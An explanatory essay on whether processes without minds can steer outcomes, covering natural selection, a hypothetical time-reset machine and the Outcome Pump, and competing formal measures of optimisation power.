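# Optimisation without a mind: how evolution, random retry and hypothetical reset machines steer outcomes

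## The claim and the terms it uses

Natural selection is the process in which inherited variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common over the generations. It has produced eyes, wings and immune systems, which nobody planned and which would be very unlikely to arise if their parts came together by chance. People who want an unlikely result, by contrast, usually picture it, work out what would lead to it, and then act. Does a process have to think, or feel anything, to bring about things that would otherwise almost never happen?

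Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the risks of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answer no to both in *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They ask the reader to imagine a time machine that runs a very simple program. It outputs a random sequence of actions and, if a particular outcome doesn't follow, travels back, "resets" the timeline and tries again until it does. Yudkowsky and Soares write that this would be "an extremely powerful and general machine for steering the future", with "no real cognition going on at all, and certainly no conscious experience". They acknowledge that physics rules the device out. Their real example is biological evolution, a far weaker optimiser that they think still shows that impressive design can happen even though the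 "designer" experiences nothing.

The reset machine is Yudkowsky and Soares's second example. Their first, in the main text, is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reasoner that would need infinite computing power. The definition fits on one line, and no step in it looks conscious. But AIXI is a slightly awkward example because some of the hypotheses it uses are so large that they would amount to whole universes, perhaps with conscious observers inside. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that those observers would not be doing the steering. The reset machine avoids this objection because it contains no hypotheses.

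The note denies both cognition and experience to the reset machine, but only experience to evolution. Whether that difference matters depends on what "cognition" and "experience" mean.

### Steering, target and baseline

A process steers when it makes outcomes from a small set much more likely than they would be without it. This set, called the target set, contains the outcomes that count as success. The baseline is the probability each outcome would have without the process. "Optimisation" means the same thing as steering.

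Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles* (1995), a book about selection processes in biology and elsewhere, gives the example of a thief with a stolen bank card. The card has a four-digit PIN, so the target set contains just one of 10,000 possible numbers. The baseline is the chance of hitting it with a single random guess, which is one in 10,000. If the thief instead tries the numbers in order from 0000, the chance of having found the PIN is a half after 5,000 attempts and reaches certainty by the 10,000th. If the cash machine swallows the card after three wrong numbers, the chance is only three in 10,000, which beats the baseline but is barely steering. Steering comes in degrees and can be measured in bits.

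The card's owner knows the number and gets it right the first time. The thief knows nothing about it but can also get into the account with enough attempts, as could a motor that pressed the keys in order. All three steer, because the definition concerns what a process does to the odds, not how it works inside. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the same supplement, makes a similar point about engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but a physicist can call them all engines because each turns some other form of energy into motion.

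The baseline is easy to find for a PIN, because anyone can list the options, but harder to find for a heat-seeking missile. Abram Demski (2019) points out in *Selection vs Control* that a missile flies only one path, so calling its target small requires saying where else it might have gone, and people may disagree about that. The reset machine has a fairly clear baseline, which is how often a single random run would produce the outcome. For natural selection, a reasonable baseline is what would happen to the same variants if none tended to leave more offspring than the others.

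### Three things "mind" can mean

Yudkowsky and Soares explain on another page of the supplement, *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, that someone who asks whether a dog is conscious may be asking any of three questions. The first is whether the dog understands things or only runs through complicated instincts. The second is whether he knows that he exists and can reflect on his own thinking. The third is whether there is something it is like to be him, so that he actually feels lonely when he yowls at an empty house.

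Yudkowsky and Soares use "conscious" only to mean having subjective experience. Self-modelling, the ability to represent one's own states and workings, is a separate question. Arguments about whether something "really" understands tend to turn into quibbles over definitions, so the less demanding notion of cognition is more useful. Cognition is processing that uses representations to choose what to do. The most important kind of representation is a world model, an internal stand-in for the world used to predict what an action would do before anyone takes it.

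These three things may turn out to go together. Some philosophers and psychologists think that modelling itself richly enough makes a mind conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the connection is so tight, but they advise keeping the senses separate either way, because using one term for all of them would mean assuming a link that somebody should have to argue for.

A person has all three, which is probably why they are so easy to confuse. A chess program has the first. It represents the board, generates possible moves and evaluates the positions they lead to before it plays one. It has little or no self-model, and few people think it feels anything. Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as intuitive that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no experiences. Philosophers mostly seem to share the intuition. In a 2020 survey of philosophers'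 opinions, which the blog post *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) summarises, 3% thought that the AI systems of the time were conscious, compared with 7% for plants, 89% for cats and 95% for adult humans.

On the usual view, natural selection has none of the three. No part of it represents a wing before wings exist. Many animals do have minds, and a peahen's choice of mate affects which genes spread, but nobody supposes that she chooses in order to shape future peacocks.

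### Searching the world and searching a model

John Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) describes two ways to search a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that does not outweigh a reference weight. The first uses a balance. You compare each rock with the reference weight and discard it if it is heavier. Otherwise, you compare it with the best rock so far and keep the heavier of the two. The rock you have when the pile runs out is the answer. The second uses a scale. You weigh every rock, enter the masses in a spreadsheet and run the same comparisons on the numbers. You then have to go back and find the winning rock, which is harder if the rocks aren't labelled.

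The procedure is the same in both cases, but the first runs on rocks and the second on a model of rocks. Wentworth calls the first "search in the territory" and the second "search in the map".

A map has advantages. You can weigh the rocks before you know what you want them for, sort the list, and later use it for a different job, such as picking out a few rocks that together weigh a given amount. But while the balance method relies only on the balance, every step that connects the map to the world can introduce an error. The scale may drift, the spreadsheet may lose a row, or you may fetch the wrong rock.

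Natural selection searches in the territory. In Demski's description, it evaluates genetic code by seeing what survives, so even harmful mutations are tested in actual organisms. The reset machine also searches in the territory, although its failed attempts leave no trace, much like the moves a chess program considers and rejects without playing them. The machine carries out each failed attempt before undoing it, and nothing inside it predicts how any attempt will go.

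Demski draws a different distinction, between selection and control. A selection process can generate many candidates and evaluate each, and only the final choice counts. A control process, such as the missile or a thermostat, has a single path, and every step on it matters. A chess program does both, because it plays a real game one move at a time and chooses each move by searching inside its model. Wentworth thinks map versus territory is usually the better way to understand the two groups. The two distinctions don't always match, since evolution is selection in Demski's terms but operates on living things rather than a model. The reset machine faces what would ordinarily be a control problem, with one future and no second chances, but its ability to go back turns this into a selection problem.

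A process steers without cognition if it determines what to try and what to keep without using a world model to predict the results. Such a process can still run tests and store information. The search with the balance includes a test and a memory of the best rock so far, the reset machine must register whether its outcome has occurred, and genomes carry forward what worked in earlier generations. None of these is a prediction of what an action would do.

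Readers of Wentworth's post objected that the line between searching a map and searching the territory is not so clean. A spreadsheet is a physical object too, so a search in the map is also a search in some part of the territory, and the difference may be one of degree. One commenter cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett's treatment of the thermostat. A thermostat could be seen as using a map so abstract that it leaves out almost everything except "too cold" and "warm enough". Demski arranges examples in a rough order, from bottle caps through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs, and suspects that things start to look like agents somewhere before the end of the list. The objection has some merit, since it would be hard to say exactly where a sensor reading becomes a model. But a thermostat's reading registers how warm the room is now, while a chess program's search concerns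 positions that do not exist yet, and the definition of cognition requires the second. By that test, the reset machine clearly lacks cognition.

The two kinds of search are easy to confuse in particular cases because their results can be so similar. Bacteria that become resistant to an antibiotic and a hacker who breaks into a secure network both get past a defence. The forum post *Optimisation* uses this pair to contrast what it calls selective and predictive optimisation. Its list of classic confusions between the two includes an old argument for the existence of God.

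### Paley, Darwin and Campbell

William Paley, an English clergyman, makes the argument at the start of *Natural Theology* (1802). He imagines crossing a heath and knocking his foot against a stone. If someone asked how the stone got there, he might answer that, for all he knew, it had lain there for ever. He thinks this answer would not do for a watch, because its parts fit together for a purpose. He concludes that the watch must have had a maker "who comprehended its construction, and designed its use", and he reasons in the same way about living things. In both cases, he infers from the fit between the parts that a mind understood them.

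Darwin explained how organisms come to fit their surroundings without assuming that anything understood how to make them fit. Organisms vary, for reasons he did not claim to know, and the variants that happen to suit their surroundings better leave more descendants. This, in Cziko's phrase, "removed all smartness from the process". In *An Alien God* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that theologians who, like Paley, inferred a creator were nearer the truth than people who thought that mice arose spontaneously from straw, because life does need an optimisation process to explain it. That process is natural selection, which is not random even though mutation is. He thinks the theologians went wrong in supposing that the maker had a mind.

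The American psychologist Donald Campbell applied the idea to thought in a 1960 paper, calling it "blind variation and selective retention". Such a process must produce variants, select among them consistently and preserve the ones selected. Campbell held that it underlies every genuine gain in knowledge and every increase in the fit between a system and its environment. He did not arrive at this view through Darwin, whom the paper never cites. Dean Simonton (2022) reports in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain published a similar account of invention in 1855, four years before the *Origin of Species*.

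"Blind" did not mean "random" either, although Simonton, who became the theory's main champion, admits he equated the two for years. Campbell never defined "blind" precisely and later tried to replace it with "unjustified", which did not catch on. If the thief with the bank card tries every number from 0000 to 9999 in order, the search is systematic but still blind, because the thief doesn't know in advance which number will work. The reset machine's search is both blind and random.

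Campbell also explained how foresight could develop from blind trial and error. Cziko illustrates this with a blind man trying to find his way out of a strange house. If he gropes along the walls, he may fall down the stairs. With a long cane, he can find the stairs by tapping instead of stepping. Sight serves the same purpose at a greater distance, and memory does so for places that are out of sight. Campbell called such substitutes for direct trials vicarious. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, an organism's stored knowledge weeds out new trials before the environment does. This idea is close to Wentworth's map but came some sixty years earlier.

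But Campbell added that the shortcuts first arose through blind variation and selection, and that they still involve blind trials. Cziko thinks this goes too far if it means that every kind of fit comes about by selection. A locksmith can press a blank key into a lock and file it according to the marks, without trying many different keys. Still, if Campbell is even roughly right about thinking, a planner and an evolving population work more alike than they appear to. Someone who imagines a new piano against the far wall, notices that it would block the bookcase and thinks again has made a failed trial without moving the piano.

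## Measuring how strongly a process steers

To compare a planner with an evolving population, you need a scale that takes no account of how either of them works. Yudkowsky proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a baseline and an ordering of the possible outcomes from worst to best. You take the outcome that actually happened, call it x, and work out how likely the baseline made a result at least that good:

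optimisation power of x = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

The answer is in bits, and each extra bit means that the baseline probability is half as large.

Suppose you toss 30 fair coins and want as many heads as possible. Only one of the 2³⁰ possible sequences, a little over a billion, is all heads, so 30 heads scores 30 bits. With 29 heads the score drops to about 25 bits, because 31 sequences have at least 29 heads. Fifteen heads, the most likely result, still scores 0.8 bits, since fair coins give 15 or more heads 57% of the time. A process that does nothing therefore tends to score a little above zero, so a small score is weak evidence of steering.

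Nothing in the formula refers to a mind. Yudkowsky talks of a "preference ordering", but the person doing the measuring can supply the ordering, and the process need not represent or care about it. A magnet under the table that pulled every coin heads up would score the same 30 bits as a practised conjuror. Yudkowsky did not think that a high score in one domain, such as the magnet's, amounted to intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

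### When it helps to call something an optimiser

You can make any result look intended by choosing the target afterwards. If the 30 coins land in a jumble of heads and tails, you could claim that some process was aiming for exactly that jumble, and the score would again be 30 bits. Yudkowsky's answer draws on Minimum Message Length, a version of Occam's razor that favours the hypothesis that gives the shortest complete description of what happened. Under this rule, a statement of what a process aims at and how powerful it is must shorten the rest of the message by more than it adds. Naming one particular jumble as the target takes 30 bits, exactly as many as listing the tosses, so the message gets no shorter. "All heads" is a short phrase that saves a bit on every toss, so over a long enough run it shortens the message overall. Naming the jumble would also start to shorten the message if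 the same one came up again the next day.

Yudkowsky adds that a process counts as optimisation only if there is no better description that leaves optimisation out. A coin that always lands heads doesn't need to be described as wanting to land heads, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as much. The magnet fails for the same reason, despite its 30 bits. Describing a process as optimisation is most useful when you can predict its outcome but not the steps it will take to get there. For example, nobody could guess which random actions the reset machine will settle on, but anyone who knows the outcome it waits for can guess the result.

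Both tests depend on who is describing the process, as Yudkowsky accepts. A mind that could follow every neuron in your head might not need the idea that you want things.

He also treats a very high score as evidence of an optimisation process, because the score measures how surprising the result would be without one. A commenter on the post objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values by ignoring what the rival hypothesis predicts. If every optimiser that might be present would manage at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though luck does that well only once in 1,024 times. The objection's logic seems right to me, and it applies to Paley too. The improbability of an eye rules out luck, but it doesn't show whether a designer or natural selection produced the eye.

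### Bottle caps and livers

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan argues against definitions on which a thing optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the thing were absent or doing something random. He counts Yudkowsky's definition among them. Defining steering by its effect on the odds is a definition of the same kind.

Filan's first counterexample, which he credits largely to Demski, is the lid on a bottle of water. The lid makes the water far less likely to evaporate or spill, but Filan thinks it is wrong to say that the lid optimises for water in the bottle, because it is a rigid object that somebody else designed for that purpose. He admits that the example isn't very strong. Yudkowsky's second test already excludes the lid, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than calling it an optimiser. Filan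 is a little uneasy about excluding things on those grounds, though, because he would still want to call a program an optimiser if it pursued a goal clumsily, in ways that its code made easy to predict.

The liver is harder to dismiss. It is complicated, and if it stopped working, Filan would die and earn nothing. Given how the rest of his body works, he can think of almost nothing else his liver could do that would leave him with more money in the bank. Yet nobody thinks that livers optimise bank balances. They break down toxins and make proteins and digestive chemicals. They evolved to serve bodies that reproduce, and reproducing has some connection with earning money.

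Filan's later *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024) describes a case that fails in the opposite direction. Filan imagines playing Go well and trying to win. Unknown to him, the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or drops dead. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so a comparison with his absence implies that he is optimising to lose.

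These cases matter because if a bottle cap steers, the claim that steering needs no mind is true but hardly worth making. A measure of steering has to distinguish natural selection from a bottle cap, and one commenter on Filan's original post suggested that the difference might be the range of circumstances in which the outcome still occurs. The commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap, with manufacturing arms, that is determined to stay on its bottle. An ordinary cap stays on in a few circumstances, but this one would stay on in almost any, even if people tried hard to remove it.

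### From a broad basin to a small target

Alex Flint built a definition around that kind of persistence in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. Flint therefore considers whether the system would still have reached the target if someone had interfered, whereas Yudkowsky considers how improbable the final result is.

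A short program for finding the square root of two can recover from interference. It starts with a guess of 1, measures the error with the function (x² − 2)², and repeatedly adjusts the guess slightly to reduce that error. If you change the guess to 3 partway through, the program still arrives at 1.41421356. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if you changed a variable while it was running. Similarly, if someone takes down some walls of an unfinished house overnight, the builders put them up again.

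Flint describes such systems along three dimensions.

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be.
- **Duality** is how clearly you can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it acts on.
- **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target and leave it just as good at reaching it.

A ball in a valley is an optimising system because it rolls to the bottom wherever you put it, even if you push it on the way. But it is only weakly robust, since a barrier would stop it. No microscopic change will make it roll somewhere else. If you add a robot built to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift it over a barrier. The robot is also an engine separate from the ball, and flipping one sign in its code might make it carry the ball to the top. But it brings new weaknesses, since cutting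 the right wire would disable it.

A tree also qualifies as an optimising system. Flint imagines one in a sealed box of soil and air, 100 metres on each side. Almost all possible arrangements of the atoms inside would be a haze of gas, yet if the box starts with a seed or a sapling, its contents move towards a full-grown tree. The tree keeps growing if it loses a branch, and may sprout a new trunk if the old one is cut through. But it has no separate part that optimises the rest. DNA doesn't fit that role because it is in every cell and does nothing without the rest of the cell, and natural selection produced the first seed but isn't in the box. To make the tree grow towards a different outcome, you would have to edit all its cells at once.

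Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because shifting one changes where they come to rest. A satellite does not qualify either, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back.

Flint's definition excludes Filan's capped bottle because the bottle has no target smaller than its basin. The water starts inside and stays inside, and a molecule moved outside would have no tendency to return. A person earning money, together with the economy around them, is an optimising system, but Flint thinks it's a mistake to ask whether the liver or some other organ does the optimising, just as it would be to ask whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan thinks the definition also handles the Go player correctly, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent.

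The reset machine is much like the robot. It has a separate engine, you could retarget it by changing the outcome it waits for, and it can withstand almost any disturbance except damage to itself. Evolution is more like the tree, if it has a target at all.

### Drawing the boundaries

Whether something counts as an optimising system under Flint's definition depends on how you describe it. A satellite in low orbit has no tendency to return to its old orbit, but air resistance will eventually bring it down, so it is an optimising system if the target is burnt wreckage. If it has thrusters that correct its path, it is an optimising system for the orbit instead. The billiard balls don't move towards any particular arrangement, but they all stop eventually, even if you nudge them, so the table is an optimising system if the target is "every ball at rest".

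The word "small" in Flint's definition is also a problem. As *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out, there are as many numbers in a narrow interval around the square root of two as there are positive numbers, so counting can't show that the program moved from a larger set to a smaller one. Showing that requires some way of weighting the possible states, which means Flint's definition needs something very like Yudkowsky's baseline.

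Some optimisers don't reach their answer by improving on earlier ones. Suppose a program has to find the x that minimises (x − 3)². It could start from a guess and move downhill, as in Flint's example, or it could differentiate the function, solve 2(x − 3) = 0 and print 3. The second program has no running guess to disturb. The computer as a whole does go from a starting state to a final one, but it is a stretch to describe its starting states as a basin around the right answer, because it holds no rough answer before the calculation begins. Yudkowsky's measure still applies, because it depends only on the answer.

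Some systems simply settle into a state, as a cup of coffee moves towards room temperature whether it starts hotter or colder. Flint considers the largest case, a universe running down towards maximum disorder. He argues that nearly all possible states are disordered, so the target isn't small and the universe is at most an extremely weak optimising system. That argument doesn't cover the ball in the valley, which he counts as an optimiser anyway. The research group Dovetail, on its page *Defining optimization*, also accepts that attractors, the states a system settles into, represent optimisation, but it considers agents the more interesting cases.

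A critical review of Flint's essay finds its definition of an "optimising system" too permissive. The review argues that the term describes what mathematicians already call a system with an attractor, and that the clause about disturbances is redundant, since a system that stays inside its basin of attraction must still reach the target. It argues that the definition should also require learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, a list of dangerous optimisers would have to include bacteria spreading an infection and self-reinforcing global warming.

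I don't think this counts against Flint if the question is whether steering can happen without a mind. But it shows that his definition covers both trivial and impressive cases, and that you learn little from calling something an optimising system until you know how much disturbance it can absorb.

### Where the baseline comes from

The bits measure avoids many of these problems, but it depends on how likely the outcome was without any steering. The 30 heads counted as 30 bits because the coins were fair. If each coin would have landed heads 90% of the time anyway, the same result would count as only 4.6 bits.

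You can find the baseline for coins by tossing them. Finding one is harder when a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, which Yudkowsky once used as an example of a process whose result you can predict but whose steps you can't. A passage from the essay *Meaning and Agency*, which a commenter quotes under *Optimisation Measures* (2023), discusses what the baseline should be in this case. You never believed that your friend would turn at random at each junction, so the natural choice, a random driver, doesn't match what you believed. To construct the baseline, you have to forget that your friend is trying to get to the airport while remembering everything else, so you must already have decided which part of the scene is the agent.

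A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) went further and argued that finding the right default "seems to me to be the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a good measure should reflect this. But to build that into the default, you would first have to know how likely tacos are in each place, which is close to what you wanted to measure. The same reader imagines two buttons, one that gives you a taco and one that gives you the best world you can conceive of. Pressing the second scores vastly more bits, although both take the same movement of a finger.

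Treating all possibilities as equally likely isn't neutral either. In *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, Dingle and Hutter (2026) argue that the best and worst solutions to a problem are, in certain circumstances, more likely than others to have short descriptions. They suggest that sampling with a bias towards simple candidates could be an effective way to search. Because "all heads" is about as simple as a sequence gets, a baseline with that bias would give it far fewer than 30 bits.

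So a figure in bits is only as reliable as the baseline it is measured against. This is less of a problem for the reset machine, whose baseline is fairly clear, than for natural selection, because nobody can rerun the history of life without selection.

### Power is not effort

The formula has no term for the number of tries. The card's owner, who types the PIN once, and the thief, who may need 10,000 attempts, both score 13.3 bits when they get into the account. The formula also doesn't record how valuable a success is. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong noted that a one-in-a-million solution scores 19.9 bits whether or not it is much better than the alternatives. He argued that we need not fear an AI whose solution is 10,000 bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter replied that such a small improvement would be due to the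 problem itself. If half of all possible solutions already achieve 99% of the available value, another hundred bits can't add much.

The measure does not count tries, which led to a longer argument. One participant complained that it gives "a brain-dead algorithm full marks", because a search through every possibility always finds the best one in the end. Another replied that the measure scores a real system with its own hardware and deadline. If the search needs a century and someone will destroy the machine in a year, the system will achieve nothing and score accordingly. This answer works for real machines, and for a thief whose card disappears after three wrong guesses, but not for the reset machine, which has unlimited tries by definition.

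Another commenter compared finding the number that makes an addition correct with finding the true and false values that satisfy a long logical formula, a task for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. You can choose the two problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either one. Their solutions then score the same number of bits, although a pocket calculator can solve the first.

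Yudkowsky deliberately left effort out of his measure. In the comments on his post, he argues that how hard a problem is depends on who is searching, since a search that gets stuck in one place may have an easy path in another. Software now exists that provably never loses at draughts from the standard opening, so if ease of calculation cancelled out optimisation, he says, playing draughts would now require none. A later commenter, who had confused power with effort for years, suggests thinking of power as what you can see from outside, and effort as roughly the number of rounds of search multiplied by the resources each round uses.

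Power, measured in bits, is the right quantity for judging whether a process without a mind can steer outcomes. It doesn't measure how much effort the process uses, so it can't be used to judge whether a process with a mind would need less.

### Attempts at a better measure

Information was a vague idea until Claude Shannon showed how to measure it in bits. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who wrote both 2023 posts, hoped to do the same for optimisation. They wanted a measure that took account of how much better one outcome is than another. A utility function can capture this because it gives each outcome a number, whereas an ordering only ranks them.

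*Optimisation Measures* gives an example in which Yudkowsky's measure is higher for the action with the lower average value. Three outcomes, with values of 0, 3 and 4, are equally likely by default. One action always produces the middle outcome, for an average value of 3. The other produces the worst outcome half the time and the best half the time, for an average value of 2. Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over the results, is 0.58 bits for the first action and 0.79 bits for the second.

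Utilities are difficult to use because their scale and zero point are arbitrary, much like those of a thermometer. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every value from the worst outcome upwards, but rejects this method because the score then depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

They then listed six conditions that a good measure should meet. It should change smoothly, not depend on the choice of scale or zero point, be zero when an action leaves expected utility unchanged, rise whenever expected utility rises, and, when an action has several possible results, equal the probability-weighted average of their values. They proved that any measure meeting all six is expected utility on a scale that puts the default at zero, so the conditions don't produce a new measure.

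Scott Garrabrant's proposal drops the last condition. It starts with a measure of how far an action disturbs the default odds, regardless of any goal. The action's score is then the smallest disturbance that could have done at least as well, so any disturbance beyond that adds nothing. If you want a fair coin to land heads, raising the chance to 90% scores about 0.74 bits on the published formula, and raising it to 99% scores 2.3. Guaranteeing heads scores infinity, compared with one bit on Yudkowsky's measure. This makes the proposal a strange measure for the reset machine, which would get an infinite score for guaranteeing a single coin toss.

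The search for a utility-based measure may have been a mistake. Alex Altair, whose view the two authors mention as a reason for doubt, thinks that optimisation requires only an ordering of outcomes. An agent choosing between gambles has to know how much better one outcome is than another, but natural selection never makes such a choice, so an ordering suits mindless processes well. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes a drawback. You can't score a whole history by adding up its states, because positions in an ordering don't add. You can only pick one state, such as the median.

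According to Dovetail's page, there is still no accepted formal definition. Some researchers have recently looked for one in physics, where Yudkowsky had already noticed a connection. If a switch decides whether the world survives, and you force it into the right position without knowing how it was set, the second law of thermodynamics requires you to put one bit of disorder somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. You care about the switch and not the photon, so the outcome ranks higher in your preference ordering.

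Daniel C generalises this in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025). The laws of physics are reversible, so different starting states must lead to different final states, and a closed system can't turn many states into few. Flint's basins can therefore exist only in part of a system, and the differences between starting states must be preserved elsewhere. The optimiser can release heat into its surroundings, or store the disorder in its own memory, like Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper who sorts gas molecules into one half of a box and ends up with a record of where each came from. If the optimiser already has information about the target, it can use that instead, and nothing else need become more disordered.

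Daniel C also wants a measure of disorder that doesn't depend on anybody's beliefs, since a demon has the same amount of free memory whatever an onlooker thinks it contains. He takes one from *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023), which bases entropy on the length of the shortest program that could describe a physical state. A gas with all its molecules in one corner has a short description and so a low entropy. The result still depends slightly on the choice of programming language, but it doesn't need the kind of baseline that caused problems in the airport and taco examples. However, it measures only how orderly a state is. A tidy heap of ash could score as well as a tidy house, so the ranking of outcomes still has to come from somewhere else.

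## The machine that resets time until it gets its outcome

The reset machine comes in two versions, with different sources of luck. The older one, the Outcome Pump from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), only monitors the outcome. You point its sensors at a coin, specify heads and flip the coin. If the coin lands tails, a tiny time machine inside the device takes the world back to before the flip, and the coin falls again. When it lands heads, the device does nothing and time carries on. As far as you can tell, you flipped the coin once and got heads.

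The 2025 version, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes part in events through random actions, which could be any machine output, such as text or signals to a motor.

The difference matters in a deterministic world, where the same starting state always leads to the same future. The Outcome Pump is useless there, because a coin that landed tails will land tails on every rerun and the device will keep resetting forever. The 2025 machine would have the same problem if its random numbers came from inside the world, because the reset would rewind the number generator along with everything else. It needs something the reset doesn't affect, either a source of randomness outside the loop or a counter that moves on to the next sequence each time.

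The number of choices the machine makes limits how far it can steer. Suppose it makes n yes-or-no choices at random. In a deterministic world, each string of choices leads to exactly one future, so the machine can reach at most 2ⁿ futures. Without resets, each string has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so every reachable future has a baseline probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ, and the machine can steer by at most n bits. A machine with ten switches can therefore reach at most 1,024 futures and steer by at most ten bits. If none of its 1,024 strings lead to success, it never stops resetting. If 16 of them do, getting one of those is worth six bits.

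This limit often leaves the machine many options. A message of 100 characters from a 32-character keyboard holds 500 bits, and the right message to the right person can change a great deal. But resetting only lets the machine pick from futures that its actions could already have led to. In a world with real chance events, the same string can lead to different futures on different runs, so the limit no longer applies, and the 2025 machine can select for lucky events in the world as well as lucky outputs of its own.

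### How resetting changes the odds

The Outcome Pump's user can give each outcome its own reset probability, using what Yudkowsky calls the future function, instead of sorting outcomes into just successes and failures. The acceptance probability, the chance that the machine lets an outcome stand, is one minus its reset probability.

Call an outcome's baseline probability p and its acceptance probability a. A single run produces that outcome and lets it stand with probability p × a. Adding up p × a for all the possible outcomes gives the chance that a run stands at all, which we can call A. Otherwise, with probability 1 − A, the machine resets and everything starts again with the same odds. The outcome can therefore win on the first run, or on the second after one reset, and so on:

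pa + (1 − A)pa + (1 − A)²pa + … = pa / A

A is the same for every outcome, so it only rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The new probability of an outcome is therefore proportional to its baseline probability times its acceptance probability. The derivation assumes that every run starts afresh with the same odds, and that at least one possible outcome has some chance of being accepted.

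If every acceptance probability is either zero or one, the result is ordinary conditional probability. The machine removes the failures and leaves the successes with the same relative odds as before. Statisticians do the same on computers by discarding rejected samples and drawing again, a method called rejection sampling.

Yudkowsky's example is a fair coin with a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails, so the machine accepts heads 1% of the time and tails 99% of the time. The probability that a run lands heads and is accepted is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. For tails it is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, which makes the odds 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The two probabilities add up to 0.5, so the machine accepts half of all runs and needs two runs on average.

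He also imagines a mysterious machine that spits out money. To get as much as possible, you might set a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. The machine would then accept a $10 outcome one time in 100 million and a $100 outcome one time in 10 million, so these nearly identical settings raise the odds of $100 over $10 by a factor of ten. Even so, $100 may still be unlikely. If the machine normally produced $10 a thousand times as often as $100, it would still produce $10 a hundred times as often after the resets.

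The acceptance probabilities are tiny so that the Outcome Pump can keep favouring larger sums when, as Yudkowsky puts it, "you don't know the best attainable maximum". If acceptance starts at one in 100 million for $10 and rises in proportion to the sum, it doesn't reach 100% until $1 billion. Accepting $10 with a probability of 10% and $100 with a probability of 100% would give the same odds between the two sums and save tens of millions of runs. But an acceptance probability can't go above 100%, so there would be no way to favour $1,000 over $100.

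### The runs that nobody remembers

A k-bit outcome has a baseline probability of 2⁻ᵏ, so the machine needs about 2ᵏ runs to reach it. For 30 bits, that is a little over a billion runs. At one second each, they take 34 years, all of which the machine undoes. At five minutes each, about as long as you might have to escape a fire, they take 10,000 years. These are averages, and a given wish has a 37% chance of taking longer than its average.

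The user doesn't notice the resets or the failed runs. In the coin example they see one flip, and in a 30-bit example they would see one very lucky event. The bits measure doesn't include the failed runs either.

Whether the 34 years really happen depends on what a reset is. Yudkowsky's *Causal Universes* (2012) describes how a computer could simulate a world whose inhabitants can change the past. The computer saves a copy of the world at short intervals, for example every nanosecond. When someone goes back from nine o'clock to eight, it loads the eight o'clock copy, inserts the traveller and continues from there. It stops processing the rest of the nine o'clock world, which Yudkowsky considers the same as ending that world and killing everyone in it. On this account, a 30-bit wish creates and destroys about a billion short futures, along with their inhabitants. The time these futures take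 really passes, but on the simulating computer's clock.

The Outcome Pump post avoids this with a bracketed remark, suggesting that physicists would call any future that contains a reset inconsistent, so it never happens and "you aren't actually killing any versions of yourself". On that view, there are no failed runs, and the only history is one that happens to contain the outcome.

Yudkowsky's *Causal Universes* shows how to find a consistent history for a toy world, a four-by-four grid of cells that are each alive or dead, over three ticks of a clock. One cell's state on the second tick depends on its state on the third, so you can't compute the world from start to finish. But a complete history is only 48 bits long, so you can list all 2⁴⁸ candidates, about 281 trillion, and throw out those that break the rules. People in a consistent world would never live through a failed attempt, but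 whoever computes the world this way still has to check an exponential number of histories. Yudkowsky doesn't know whether people in a history found this way would have had real experiences.

### When the machine breaks first

A device that runs a billion times has a billion chances to fail. Yudkowsky allows for this by saying that if you ask for something too unlikely, the time machine will suffer "a spontaneous mechanical failure" before the outcome occurs. The rule for the new odds shows how unlikely the outcome must be for the machine to fail first.

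If the machine breaks, that outcome stands, because a broken machine can't reset anything. Suppose each run has a chance p of success and a chance e of breaking the machine, and every other result leads to a reset. Success and breakdown both have an acceptance probability of one, so the chance that the machine succeeds before it breaks is p/(p + e). The table gives the results for a machine that breaks once in a billion runs, but the run counts and times are for a machine that never breaks.

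| Size of the wish | Average runs needed | Time at one second a run | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 17 minutes | 99.9999% |
| 20 bits | 1.05 million | 12 days | 99.9% |
| 30 bits | 1.07 billion | 34 years | 48% |
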